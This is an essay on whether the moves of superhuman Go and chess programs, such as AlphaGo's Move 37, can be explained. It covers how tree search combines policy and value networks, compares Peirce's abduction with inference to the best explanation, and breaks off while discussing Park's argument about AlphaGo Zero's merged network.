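# Whether superhuman AI decisions can be explained: abduction, inference to the best explanation and theories of explanation

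## How a superhuman program chooses a move, and what there is to explain

A chess program first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and a Go program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The leading programs in both games are now superhuman, meaning they reliably beat the best human players on equal terms. Experts can make sense of many of the programs' moves after some study, but there are others whose purpose they cannot identify. Whether anyone can explain those moves depends partly on how the programs work and partly on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have long disputed. Philosophers call the reasoning that leads to an explanation "abduction" or "inference to the best explanation", and many writers treat the two as the same.

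Humans can no longer compete with the top Go programs on equal terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, lost one game to the program KataGo and then won two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). But he began with two extra stones on the board and had extra time to think.

### Move 37

The best-known puzzling move comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Placed stones never move, and each side tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles. The puzzling move was move 37 of the second game, in which AlphaGo played Black. It placed a stone at P10 (blog post *stonefight at the goke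 corral*, 2016), which is halfway up the board on the fifth line from the right-hand edge.

Go players call this move a shoulder hit. The player places a stone diagonally above an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. The target is usually on the third line, but Lee's stone was on the fourth, which players noted as unusual that day in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*. Pressing from the fifth line gives the player influence over the centre but lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth. Teachers had long considered this a poor trade for the player pressing.

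According to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, one of the match commentators double-checked his screens in case someone had made a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, says there that the move "goes against all conventional teaching". Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. The American Go E-Journal reported that, according to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, the program's own estimate favoured AlphaGo from the midway point of the game, while professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

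DeepMind's engineers then examined the program and found that it had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, traces the figure to a neural network inside AlphaGo that had learned to predict the moves of strong players on an online Go server. Nobody could check this prediction by counting how often such players chose the move, because the position had come up only once. About 325 points on the board were empty, so a person choosing among them at random would play P10 about thirty times as often as the network predicted a strong player would. By that estimate, strong players would avoid the point.

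A low probability like this doesn't show that a move is good or that a machine played it. Google gave the same odds, one in 10,000, for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Hassabis points out in the Google Arts & Culture piece that anyone can be original at Go by playing at random.

Move 37 was a good move that almost no human would have considered, which is enough to raise the question of explanation, but it probably did not decide the game. Hassabis calls it the critical move that helped AlphaGo win. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. But KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes after Move 37, and it rates other moves in the position about as highly.

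### Policy, value and search

Go is too large for a program to find the best move by following every possible continuation to the end, as programs have done for checkers. Dean puts a typical game at around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. AlphaGo used two learned functions to choose a tiny part of that tree to examine.

The policy assigns each legal move in a position a probability of being worth considering or playing. AlphaGo's makers first trained its policy to imitate human players, using about 30 million of their moves. Without looking ahead, this version won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program. The makers then had a copy of it play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it after each result to make the choices in won games more likely. The improved copy beat Pachi 85%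 of the time.

The second function is the value, an estimate of who will win from a position. Ideally it would give the chance of winning against a perfect opponent, but no data exist for that, so the engineers had the improved policy play another 30 million games against itself and trained a network to predict each game's result from a single position in it. Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes the policy as narrowing the search to plausible moves and the value as shortening it, because the program can estimate the winner without playing every line to the end.

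Search combines the two by trying out sequences of future moves and using their evaluations to choose the present move. The method in AlphaGo and most of its successors is Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs had already used for about a decade. It builds a tree of positions through many short passes, called simulations, each of which runs as follows.

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program picks a move by a fixed rule (given below), then picks a reply by the same rule from the opponent's side, and continues until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
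2. It adds that position to the tree and evaluates it with the value function. AlphaGo also played some games out to the end with a quick, crude policy and used the results as a second estimate. The policy supplies probabilities for the moves available from the new position.
3. It carries the evaluation back along the path it came by. Every move on the path gets one more visit, and its average value shifts a little towards the new result.

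When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same arrangement in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, where one network with two outputs performs both functions. Visit counts are a safer basis for choosing a move than the highest average, because an average over one or two visits can be a fluke. A move collects thousands of visits only if it keeps looking good as the search finds better replies to it.

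Everything then turns on the rule in step 1. In its common form, the program picks the move with the highest score, where

$$\text{score} = Q + c \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here *Q* is the average value the move has earned so far, on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). *P* is the probability the policy gave the move, usually called its prior. *n* is the number of times the search has tried this move from this position, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from the position, and *c* is a constant that the programmers set. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few tries. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly as the search tries other moves, so the search eventually tries even a move with a tiny prior.

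### A worked example

Suppose a position has two moves worth considering. The policy gives one, the favourite, a prior of 60%, and every evaluation of it is 0.50, an even game. The other, the outsider, has a prior of 1%, and every evaluation of it would be 0.58. We set *c* to 1.5, start untried moves with *Q* at 0, and ignore the other legal moves. Real evaluations change as the tree grows, but we keep them constant here to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

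The first simulation goes to the favourite, because it has the higher prior. After that, the favourite scores 0.50 plus a bonus of 0.9 × √*N* / (1 + *N*), and the outsider scores 0.015 × √*N*. After 100 simulations, the outsider scores 0.15 and the favourite 0.59. The two scores meet when √*N* is about 35, so the program first tries the outsider after 1,229 simulations.

| Simulations so far | Visits: favourite / outsider | Score of favourite | Score of outsider | Move played if the search stops here |
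|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 / 0 | 0.5891 | 0.1500 | favourite |
| 1,229 | 1,229 / 0 | 0.5257 | 0.5259 | favourite |
| 1,230 | 1,229 / 1 | 0.5257 | 0.8430 | favourite |
| 2,000 | 1,229 / 771 | 0.5327 | 0.5809 | favourite |
| 2,459 | 1,229 / 1,230 | 0.5363 | 0.5806 | outsider |

The outsider's first trial replaces its assumed value of 0 with a real evaluation of 0.58, and its score never falls below that afterwards. The favourite's score is 0.50 plus a bonus that grows slowly, and it does not get another simulation until the total reaches about 12,000. Until then every simulation goes to the outsider, which draws level in visits at 2,458 simulations and leads from the next one on.

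The waiting time depends heavily on settings that have nothing to do with Go. If the programmers start untried moves at 0.50 instead of 0, the outsider gets its first trial after 60 simulations. If the prior is one in 10,000, the figure for Move 37, the first trial comes after some 11 million simulations when untried moves start at 0, or after 6,000 when they start at 0.50. None of these are AlphaGo's actual settings, but they show how a search can arrive at a move that the policy all but rules out. AlphaGo's search must have done something like this, since by Dean's account it took its suggestions from the same imitation network that produced the one-in-10,000 estimate.

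Later programs can find some moves with less search. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela's policy learns to reproduce the visit counts of earlier searches, so it can strongly favor a move before searching, even if that move once took thousands of simulations to find. KataGo trains its policy in much the same way, and a recent version gives Move 37 a prior probability of roughly 25%.

### What the programs report

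Players now study with these programs every day, and the programs report much more than a move. For each candidate move, they show a win rate, which is the value after search expressed as a percentage. KataGo adds a score estimate, the predicted number of points by which one side will finish ahead. This helps in lopsided positions, where a careless move may lose ten points but barely change the win rate. The Docs.rs documentation for the software library *katago-analysis 0.1.2* lists further items that KataGo returns for every move: the visits, the prior, the spread of the score estimate, and a "human prior", which is the probability that a human player would choose the move. An amateur can now look up, for any move, the kind of number that DeepMind's engineers had to retrieve for Move 37.

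The programs also show a principal variation, the predicted sequence of best play for both sides. Roughly, it starts with the candidate move and follows the most-visited reply at each step. Its first few moves are based on many simulations, and its last few on very few.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) argue in *The Game Is Not over Yet* that how much this output helps a player understand a move depends on what the player could already see. It is most useful when the idea was within the player's reach but depended on one key later move, because the principal variation shows that move and so makes the idea clear. More often, they think, the program chooses a move because it evaluates the whole board better than the player does. The variation is then a series of reasonable-looking moves that leaves the program's side slightly better off for no visible reason.

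### Two questions about one move

Someone who asks "Why that move?" may want to know why the program chose it or why it is good. The first question is about how the program works. The second is about the game, so its answer doesn't depend on who played the move or why.

The first question has a complete answer in the worked example. The program played the outsider because the value function returned 0.58 for it and 0.50 for the favourite, *c* was 1.5, and the search ran past 2,458 simulations. The network's weights, and the games that shaped them, explain in turn why the value function returned 0.58. All of this may be true without helping a player understand the position. The 0.58 indicates that the outsider is good, or at least that the network rates it as good, but it doesn't identify a reason, such as a weak group that the stone protects or a threat that the opponent cannot meet.

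It fails in the other direction too. A strong player could study the outsider and find out exactly what makes it work. That would explain why the move is good but not why the program plays it, because the same program in the same position plays the favourite if its operator stops it at 2,000 simulations. The outsider is just as good a move at that point as at 2,459 simulations, and the program already scores it higher than the favourite, 0.58 against 0.50.

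The value function can also be wrong. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen cite the fourth game of the Seoul match, which Lee won, as a case in which AlphaGo misjudged a position. When such an error leads the program to choose a bad move, the engineers can still explain in full why it chose that move, but nobody can explain why the move is good.

Researchers can sometimes determine whether a move is good without consulting the program that chose it. Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo's choices with those of an exact solver, which computes perfect play, on Go endgame puzzles small enough to solve. They tested strong and weak networks, with different amounts of search and with none. The solver determines which moves are right, while the network and the amount of search matter only for explaining why KataGo chose its move. The same distinction applies to Move 37, which was played at P10 on a full board.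 AlphaGo chose it through search, despite giving it a prior probability of one in 10,000, whereas KataGo's policy proposes it straight away. The two programs reached the move differently, but whatever makes P10 good in that position is the same for both.

The first question was answered almost immediately. The broadcast of the third game opened with a long discussion of P10, in which a member of the AlphaGo team explained how the move had come about. Dean quotes a DeepMind engineer who, in a documentary, called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Dean basically agrees, on the grounds that the parts were standard and the achievement lay in the scale and the engineering. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but its papers gave enough detail for others to rebuild it. Anyone can now download KataGo's code and weights, run the search on any position, and read off the priors, evaluations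 and visits that led to the move.

Experts still say that such moves are unexplained. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, the second of whom works for Japan's Go association, write that a program cannot explain its moves beyond giving an estimated winning probability and perhaps a score. They add that human teachers can still say why a particular move is good or bad, which the programs cannot do. Hassabis remarks that top professionals often say they played a move because it "felt right", so they are not a good source on how they chose it. Yet they can often show a student afterwards what the move does. For a program's move, we have a full record of the choice but no account of what the move does.

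A player who asks about Move 37 wants something to use in the next game, where the stones will stand elsewhere and the 0.58 will not apply. It therefore seems too quick to say that the record of the search is the whole explanation and that players who want more are asking for a comforting story. It is less clear that every good move has an explanation players could reuse. A move may be better than its rivals by half a point, for many small reasons across the board, with no idea behind it that anyone could apply to another position.

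## How abduction differs from inference to the best explanation

Someone who wants to understand the idea behind a program's move has to think of a purpose the move might serve and decide whether to believe that explanation. The first step is abduction in its original sense, which means forming a hypothesis that would account for a surprising fact and is worth testing. The second is inference to the best explanation (IBE), which means accepting a hypothesis as true or probable because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. But philosophers today mostly say "abduction" when they mean IBE, as Igor Douven notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). In formal computer science, an "abductive explanation" is instead a minimal set of input facts that guarantees a program's output.

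In an invented chess position, much easier than Move 37, White is attacking and an expert watching expects the attack to go on. Instead, the program moves White's king one square, from g1 into the corner at h1. This is a quiet move, one that captures nothing, gives no check and makes no direct threat. The expert thinks of three possible purposes. The move may clear g1 for a rook to support the advance of the pawn in front of it. It may take the king off a diagonal that White opened earlier by advancing a pawn, where Black's queen could give check. Or it may pass the turn, because any active move would commit White too early.

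### Peirce's schema

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher and scientist, coined the word "abduction" and kept revising what he meant by it for some fifty years. Readers commonly complain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, that no coherent picture emerges. His best-known statement comes from lectures he gave at Harvard in 1903, and it has three lines:

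1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Here C is the fact that the program moved its king in the middle of an attack, and A might be that the king needed to leave the diagonal. If A is true, we would expect a strong player to make this move, so the expert has reason to suspect A. She has the same kind of reason to suspect the other two purposes.

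In his later writings, Peirce deliberately kept the conclusion of an abduction weak. Paavola's *Abduction through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic* (2004) shows that Peirce consistently took it to be a guess, a question, or a suggestion that something may be so. In 1867 he had presented abduction as an argument that something is *probably* the case. His 1878 example inferred that some white beans came from a particular bag because all the beans from that bag were white. He later decided that he had been confusing abduction with induction, and that his arguments with probable conclusions had not been abductions.

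In Peirce's mature theory, abduction is only the first stage of an inquiry. The inquirer then deduces what else should be true if the hypothesis is true, and finally tests those consequences. Peirce called this testing induction.

Any surprising fact has countless possible explanations. Peirce imagined a physicist who sees a new phenomenon in the laboratory and cannot rule out in advance that it was caused by the planets, or by a mystical word spoken by the dowager empress of China. Physicists don't consider such explanations, and Peirce thought they usually come close to the right hypothesis within a dozen guesses. He credited this to an instinct for guessing, which he called insight, and supposed that it evolved because ancestors who guessed badly about their surroundings did not survive. As Mohammadian notes in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, Peirce himself saw that there is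 no reason to expect an instinct that evolved for hunting and dealing with other people to be good at guessing about atoms. Experts in games may face a similar limit. Their sense of what a move could be for comes largely from human games, so their guesses ought to be least reliable for moves that no human would play.

When several hypotheses come to mind, the inquirer has to decide which to test first. Peirce treated this as a question of economy. He preferred hypotheses that take few resources to test, are simple and broad in scope, and are easy to refute if they are false. Mohammadian's example is the faint signal that the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up in 1964 and 1965 from parts of the sky where they expected none. The possible causes included New York City, the pigeons nesting in their antenna, and a recent nuclear test. It made sense to start with New York,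 because they only had to point the antenna at the city, whereas to rule out the nuclear test they had to watch for a long time to see if the signal faded. The signal turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang, a hypothesis they had not thought of themselves but heard about in a casual conversation.

Ranking a hypothesis first in this way does not make it more likely to be true. Peirce wrote that abduction "commits us to nothing" and only puts a hypothesis on the "docket of cases to be tried".

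### Frankfurt's objection

Peirce also said that abduction is the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas, but the schema conflicts with that claim. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second line, so anyone who reaches that line must already have thought of A. Our expert cannot reason that the king move makes sense if the diagonal is dangerous until it has occurred to her that the diagonal might be dangerous, so the step to line 3 cannot have produced the idea.

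Pfister (2022), in *Towards a theory of abduction based on conditionals*, accepts a reply from the Peirce scholar Douglas Anderson, who argued that the lines of the schema are in logical order, not temporal order, so A can enter the premise and the conclusion at the same moment. This shows only that A need not have come earlier. Mohammadian objects that it may still have come earlier, in which case something other than abduction produced it. Mohammadian also takes a sharper form of the objection from Michael Hoffmann, that the schema includes nothing about where A comes from. Even if gravity would account for a falling apple, that does not explain how Newton came to think of gravity.

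Another option is to change the schema. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, replaces the second line with background knowledge which implies that some hypothesis is a possible and fairly plausible explanation. The background knowledge need not contain the hypothesis, so the conclusion can be new. This works well for the king move, because a chess expert knows that kings on open diagonals run into checks and that rooks need open squares, and she can find all three purposes by going through what she knows. It seems less helpful for a move based on an idea that nobody has had before. Schurz separates selective abduction, which picks from known kinds of explanation, from creative abduction, which introduces new concepts, and we would most like to understand the creative kind.

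Frankfurt considered a more modest reading, on which abduction picks out hypotheses that deserve a test rather than inventing them. He rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact, so a rule that admits all of them filters out nothing. Douven replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this takes "account for" too loosely. A hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would explain it satisfactorily. He leaves it to Peirce scholars to say whether Peirce meant "account for" in this stricter sense.

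Mohammadian's solution is to stop treating the schema as central to the theory. On this reading, abduction has two phases. Insight produces a few hypotheses, and the inquirer then uses deliberate rules to rank them for testing. Mohammadian answers the objection that an instinctive guess can't be part of an inference by arguing that Peirce found an involuntary step even in deduction, where we cannot help seeing that the conclusion follows.

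Frankfurt seems to me right about the three lines, which describe what makes a hypothesis worth testing once someone has it. But the comparison with IBE doesn't depend on whether he is right, because on all these readings of Peirce's later view, the inquirer ends up with a hypothesis to test but is not yet justified in believing it.

### Harman's argument

The phrase "inference to the best explanation" (IBE) comes from Gilbert Harman. In *Inferencia a la mejor explicación*, the Spanish translation of his English paper, Harman (1965) argued that induction, in the ordinary sense of generalising from cases, is never a justified form of inference in its own right, and that where it is justified, it is a special case of IBE.

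Harman starts with inferences that don't look like generalisations. A detective concludes that the butler did it, a physicist infers that atoms exist, and we infer that a man who snatches his hand from a stove is in pain. In each case someone accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than the alternatives, so we need inference to the best explanation anyway. Harman then argues that it makes a separate rule of induction unnecessary. Suppose a player has looked at fifty games in which a program pushed the pawn at the edge of the board, and infers that it nearly always does. This is reasonable if the program's habit best explains the fifty games, but not if a friend with a theory about edge pawns chose the games. We can distinguish these cases by asking what best explains the sample, but not by using a bare rule of generalising from observed cases.

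A further argument concerns knowledge. Suppose someone reads a true statement in an authoritative reference book, but it is there only because a misprint turned a falsehood into a truth. The reader has good grounds for believing the statement but still doesn't know it. Harman's diagnosis is that the inference relies on a false intermediate conclusion, or lemma, that the sentence is in the book because an expert believed it. The lemma is part of the explanation if we describe the reader as explaining why the sentence is there, but it has no place if we describe the reader as merely projecting the book's past accuracy onto a new sentence.

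Harman says very little about what makes one explanation better than another, except that the better one may be simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc, or able to explain more. He does insist that we are justified in accepting a hypothesis only if we can reject its rivals.

### Lipton on likely and lovely explanations

Peter Lipton did the most to fill this gap. His account starts from potential explanations, which are the hypotheses that would explain the evidence if they were true. We are supposed to infer the best of them, but Lipton points out in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000) that "best" can mean two things. The likeliest explanation is the one that is most probably true, and the loveliest is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is likely but not lovely, since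 it is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing.

Advice to infer the most likely explanation would be empty, because we wanted to know how to tell what is likely. Lipton therefore takes IBE to be the claim that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. The features that make an explanation lovely are usually called explanatory virtues. Lipton's list includes scope, precision, simplicity, the description of a mechanism, and the unification of seemingly unrelated facts. He adds that we should accept none of the available explanations if even the best isn't good enough, and that we may accept two if they are compatible.

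Many requests for explanation are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than another. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Lipton's favourite case is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in nineteenth-century Vienna, whose hospital had two maternity wards, one with far more deaths from childbed fever than the other. Semmelweis asked what differed between the wards. This disposed of epidemics and diet, which affected both alike. Women in the two wards gave birth in different positions, so he changed the position in the worse ward, without effect. But only in that ward did medical students examine women after coming straight from autopsies, and when he made the students disinfect their hands, the death rate fell to the level of the other ward. (The historical Semmelweis was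 less methodical. Dana Tulodziecki, a philosopher of science, has shown that he sometimes ignored alternative explanations that were available to him.)

In *Abduction*, Mohammadian reconstructs the fuller account in Lipton's 2004 book as three steps. First, background beliefs and the choice of contrast narrow a vast number of potential explanations to a few plausible ones. Observation and experiment then eliminate some of those. Finally, if more than one is left, the scientist ranks them by their explanatory virtues and accepts the highest-ranked one.

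Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of IBE, argues that an explanation's loveliness is no reason to think it true, because better explanations carry more information and a more detailed claim has more ways of being false. This is clearly right when one explanation merely adds to another. "The king left the diagonal because a check there would have cost White a pawn four moves later" is a lovelier explanation than "the king left the diagonal because a check there would have hurt", but it cannot be more probable. Douven replies that the argument does not apply to rival explanations with different content, such as the diagonal and the rook. Van Fraassen also objects that the best explanation we have thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Some psychological evidence also supports the critics. In 2007, Tania Lombrozo found that people in some situations grossly overestimate the probability of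 the simpler explanation.

Lipton's positive argument is that the explanations scientists judge likeliest also tend to be the lovely ones, which is what we'd expect if loveliness guided their judgement. That argument is itself an inference to the best explanation, so it won't persuade anyone who distrusts the method. It also describes how scientists reason without showing that they are right to reason that way.

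### Explanation and probability

Most philosophers who study evidence now work with degrees of belief and update them by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *H* and new evidence *E*,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H) \times P(H)}{P(E)}$$

*P(H)* is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, *P(E | H)* is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and *P(E)* is how probable the evidence was overall. Suppose our expert thinks exactly one of her three purposes is the main reason the king move is good. She gives the rook 50%, the diagonal 30% and passing the turn 20%. She then notices that the program's second choice was to put a bishop on the diagonal, where it would block the queen's check. She thinks there was a 60% chance of this if the diagonal is what matters and a 10% chance if it isn't. Multiplying gives 0.05, 0.18 and 0.02, which add up to 0.25. Dividing each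 by that total raises the diagonal to 72% and lowers the rook to 20% and passing the turn to 8%.

This calculation doesn't refer to explanation. But Lipton held that IBE and Bayes' rule are compatible, because people can use explanatory considerations to choose the numbers they put in. Our expert might have chosen 60% because the diagonal would explain the bishop move so well.

Douven is prepared to let IBE depart from Bayes' rule, for example by giving extra probability to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. If we add ten percentage points to the diagonal and rescale the total to 100%, the diagonal ends up at about 75%. Van Fraassen objects that anyone who follows such a rule can be led to accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Douven answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such a loss may be worth risking if the rule leads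 to a high probability for the true hypothesis sooner, as it may do on average in a world like ours. He adds that whether someone can be exploited depends on their decision rules as well as their updating rule. In experiments he ran with Jonah Schupbach, people's updates departed from Bayes' rule in the direction of the better explanation, and Douven later found that the participants who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate.

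Whichever rule is right, both produce degrees of belief. Peirce's ranking of hypotheses for testing produces nothing of the sort.

### Are they the same inference?

Those who treat abduction and IBE as the same inference have mostly done so in passing, and Mohammadian observes that they usually give no argument. Harman remarked that IBE "corresponds approximately" to what others had called by several names, including abduction and the method of hypothesis. Ian Hacking wrote in 1983 that IBE was an old idea that Peirce had called abduction, and Lipton described Peirce's abduction as one version of IBE.

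Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, thinks critics have been unfair to Harman, who said only that IBE corresponds "approximately" to abduction and was not doing Peirce scholarship. Aizawa also points out that Peirce once called abduction the operation of *adopting* an explanatory hypothesis, which sounds like IBE. On Aizawa's reading of Harman, IBE is warranted abduction, meaning that the reasoner has dealt with the rival hypotheses. Peirce's early work also gives some support to the view that abduction and IBE are close, since the conclusions of his 1867 arguments were qualified with "probably".

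The opposite view is that abduction and inference to the best explanation (IBE) are different inferences with different purposes. McAuliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, argues that abduction generates and selects hypotheses to test, whereas IBE decides which of several competing explanations to regard as true, and that "abduction" has never been a proper synonym for IBE. Gerhard Minnameier reaches a similar conclusion by comparing IBE with Peirce's three kinds of inference. IBE judges hypotheses in the light of evidence, so it is closest to what Peirce called induction. Daniel Campos goes further and denies that abduction is even an ancestor of IBE. That looks too strong, because even McAuliffe, who also denies that Peirce's abduction was a forerunner of IBE, allows that Peirce's early work was one in a sense.

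Mohammadian takes a position in between. Abduction and IBE both narrow an enormous pool of possible explanations to a short list, and both rank hypotheses by much the same virtues. But only abduction includes coming up with the hypotheses, and Peirce ranks hypotheses before testing them, while Lipton ranks those that have survived the tests. Mohammadian traces each difference to an episode in the history of philosophy.

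The first episode began in 1936, when Ernest Nagel criticised Hans Reichenbach's theory of scientific reasoning in a book review and cited Peirce in support. Reichenbach replied in January 1938 that philosophers must separate how a scientist arrives at a theory, a matter for psychology, from how the theory relates to the evidence, a matter for logic. He complained that Peirce's remarks on abduction suffered from "an unfortunate obscurity" because they mixed the two. A generation of philosophers accepted the separation and left the study of how hypotheses arise to psychologists. Lipton devised his account as an improvement on the work of one of these philosophers, Carl Hempel, and included little about where hypotheses come from.

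Philosophers also came to recognize that several hypotheses may fit all the evidence equally well, which they call underdetermination. Peirce expected enough testing to leave a single true explanation, so he needed a ranking only to decide the order of the tests. Lipton expected some hypotheses to remain tied on the evidence, so he needed a ranking to choose between them.

I find the first half of this history well supported, since Reichenbach criticizes abduction by name. The second half depends on Peirce not having known about underdetermination, which is largely an argument from silence. At least one scholar, P. D. Magnus, reads a 1903 passage as Peirce's response to underdetermination.

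### Pursuit or belief

Abduction entitles you to pursue a hypothesis, that is, to spend time and money testing it, while IBE entitles you to believe it, teach it, and rely on it in your next game.

A virtue such as simplicity can serve different purposes in abduction and IBE. Peirce preferred simple hypotheses because they take fewer resources to test, while Lipton took simplicity as a sign of truth. So it can be sensible to test a hypothesis first while thinking it probably false, as long as the test takes few resources, but it would make no sense to accept a hypothesis as the best explanation while thinking it probably false. I think this shows that the mature Peirce's abduction is not the same inference as IBE, though it is no objection to Mohammadian's view that the two share much of their machinery.

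The division would be less clear if IBE justified only pursuing hypotheses, not believing them. Pfister reports that several recent writers hold this view, on the grounds that virtues like scope and precision show how informative a hypothesis is, not whether it is true. Darwin's theory of heredity had many explanatory virtues, but biologists rejected it for lack of evidence. Physicists rely on both quantum mechanics and general relativity, which contradict each other, so they can hardly believe that both are true. Darwin's case counts against accepting a theory for its virtues alone. It is less of a problem for Lipton, who ranks hypotheses only after they have passed their tests. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are a harder case for him, because both have passed a great many tests.

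### The king move from start to finish

Our expert has three possible purposes for the move in mind. She will first check whether White is passing the turn, which she thinks is the least likely purpose but the easiest to test. If the move does nothing else, some other harmless move should be about as good, and the program shows a win rate for every candidate. Next she will check the rook and then the diagonal, which takes more work. The abduction is over once she has this list and its order. If a student asked her at that point why the move is good, she should say that she doesn't know yet.

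Then she runs the tests. Every other harmless move has a clearly lower win rate, so she drops the idea of passing the turn. The rook does go to g1 in the principal variation, but only at the sixth move, where the program has looked at few alternatives. To test the diagonal, she enters the attacking move she had expected and lets the program reply for Black. The program gives check with the queen along the diagonal, and White's attack loses momentum.

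She now compares the two surviving hypotheses as explanations. The diagonal hypothesis explains both the program's second choice, the bishop move that blocks the queen, and why the king moved now rather than a few moves later, while the rook hypothesis explains neither. She concludes that the king move is good mainly because it avoids the check. This is an inference to the best explanation, and she may now tell the student her conclusion.

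| What the expert does | Peirce's name for it | Place in Lipton's account |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks of three purposes | Abduction | Only the narrowing to a short list |
| Decides which to test first | Abduction | None |
| Works out what each one predicts | Deduction | Testing |
| Checks the predictions with the program | Induction | Testing |
| Compares the survivors as explanations | None | Ranking by loveliness |
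| Accepts the diagonal | None, if a rival has survived the tests | Conclusion |

Versions of IBE differ slightly in where it begins. Lipton includes the tests, while a narrower reading includes only the last two rows. Both versions end in acceptance, whereas abduction stops before the tests begin. Here the expert did both abduction and IBE, but on some views a program can do one or the other itself, because its policy generates a few candidate moves out of many and its search selects one.

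Harman's point about lemmas matters for the last row. From a fact about the program, that it played the king move, the expert inferred a claim about the game, that the move avoids a harmful check. She had to assume that the screen showed the right move, that the search had run long enough, and that the value function had judged the position well. A commentator was checking the first of these assumptions when he double-checked his screens after Move 37. The others can also fail, as in the fourth game in Seoul, where an observer who assumed that AlphaGo's moves were good could have mistaken an error for a purposeful move.

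## Whether the programs themselves reason by abduction

A Go program proposes candidate moves and then assesses them, which looks like abduction followed by inference to the best explanation (IBE). *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* (Park, 2022) examines an argument based on this similarity. If the argument is sound, AlphaGo reasoned partly in a way that people can follow, and DeepMind made its later programs harder to explain when it merged the part that proposes moves with the part that assesses them.

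### Park's argument

Woosuk Park, a philosopher at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, gives the argument to an imaginary critic who suspects DeepMind of making its programs less explainable on purpose. He sets it out in ten overlapping steps, which come down to these:

1. AlphaGo had two separate neural networks, one for the policy and one for the value.
2. The policy network works like abduction.
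3. The value network works like IBE.
4. While the two jobs were separate, people could in principle make sense of AlphaGo's choices.
5. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned only by playing against itself, has a single network for both jobs, as do the programs that came after it.
6. So the later programs are harder to explain.
7. DeepMind merged the networks deliberately, so it made its programs less explainable on purpose.

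Park treats the two claims about the networks as facts and the two comparisons as his own assumptions. He bases the comparisons on Minnameier's distinction between abduction and IBE. He supports the claim that the old division of labour made sense to people by citing DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The paper reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than the chess program Deep Blue had. AlphaGo made up for this by using the policy network to choose positions more intelligently and the value network to judge them more precisely, an approach the paper called "perhaps closer to how humans play".

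Park's example comes from an informal game between AlphaGo, playing Black, and Fan Hui. At one point the policy network gave one move a probability of 60%, another 35%, and less than 1% to everything else. The 60% move was the natural one because it secured plenty of territory and threatened to capture two white stones, so White would have to answer and Black would keep the initiative. The 35% move invaded White's bottom-right corner and destroyed territory there, but it didn't threaten to kill White's group and it left White a chance to counterattack. Park and three co-authors had written in 2019 that most players, even advanced ones, would choose the natural move without much thought.

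The value network gave Black a 54% chance of winning after the invasion and 50% after many other moves, and it rated the natural move very low. AlphaGo invaded, and Fan Hui counterattacked, but he said afterwards that he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted. In Park's comparison, the policy network had produced two ideas and the value network had selected the better one.

Park replies that the critic begs the question by assuming that a program without a separate policy network cannot use abduction. When the policy and value networks are merged, the single network still has to do the work of both, so both abduction and IBE can still take place in it.

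He then asks whether the abduction in the merged network is left over from the old policy network, comes from the value side, or both. He thinks it very unlikely that all of it comes from the old policy network, because then the merger would hardly have changed anything.

### What DeepMind merged

Much of the answer is in the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). It describes a network in which a shared stack of 39 or 79 layers, depending on the version, turns the board into a set of internal features. Two branches take these features as input. The policy branch has two layers and produces 362 numbers, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value branch has three layers and produces a single number.

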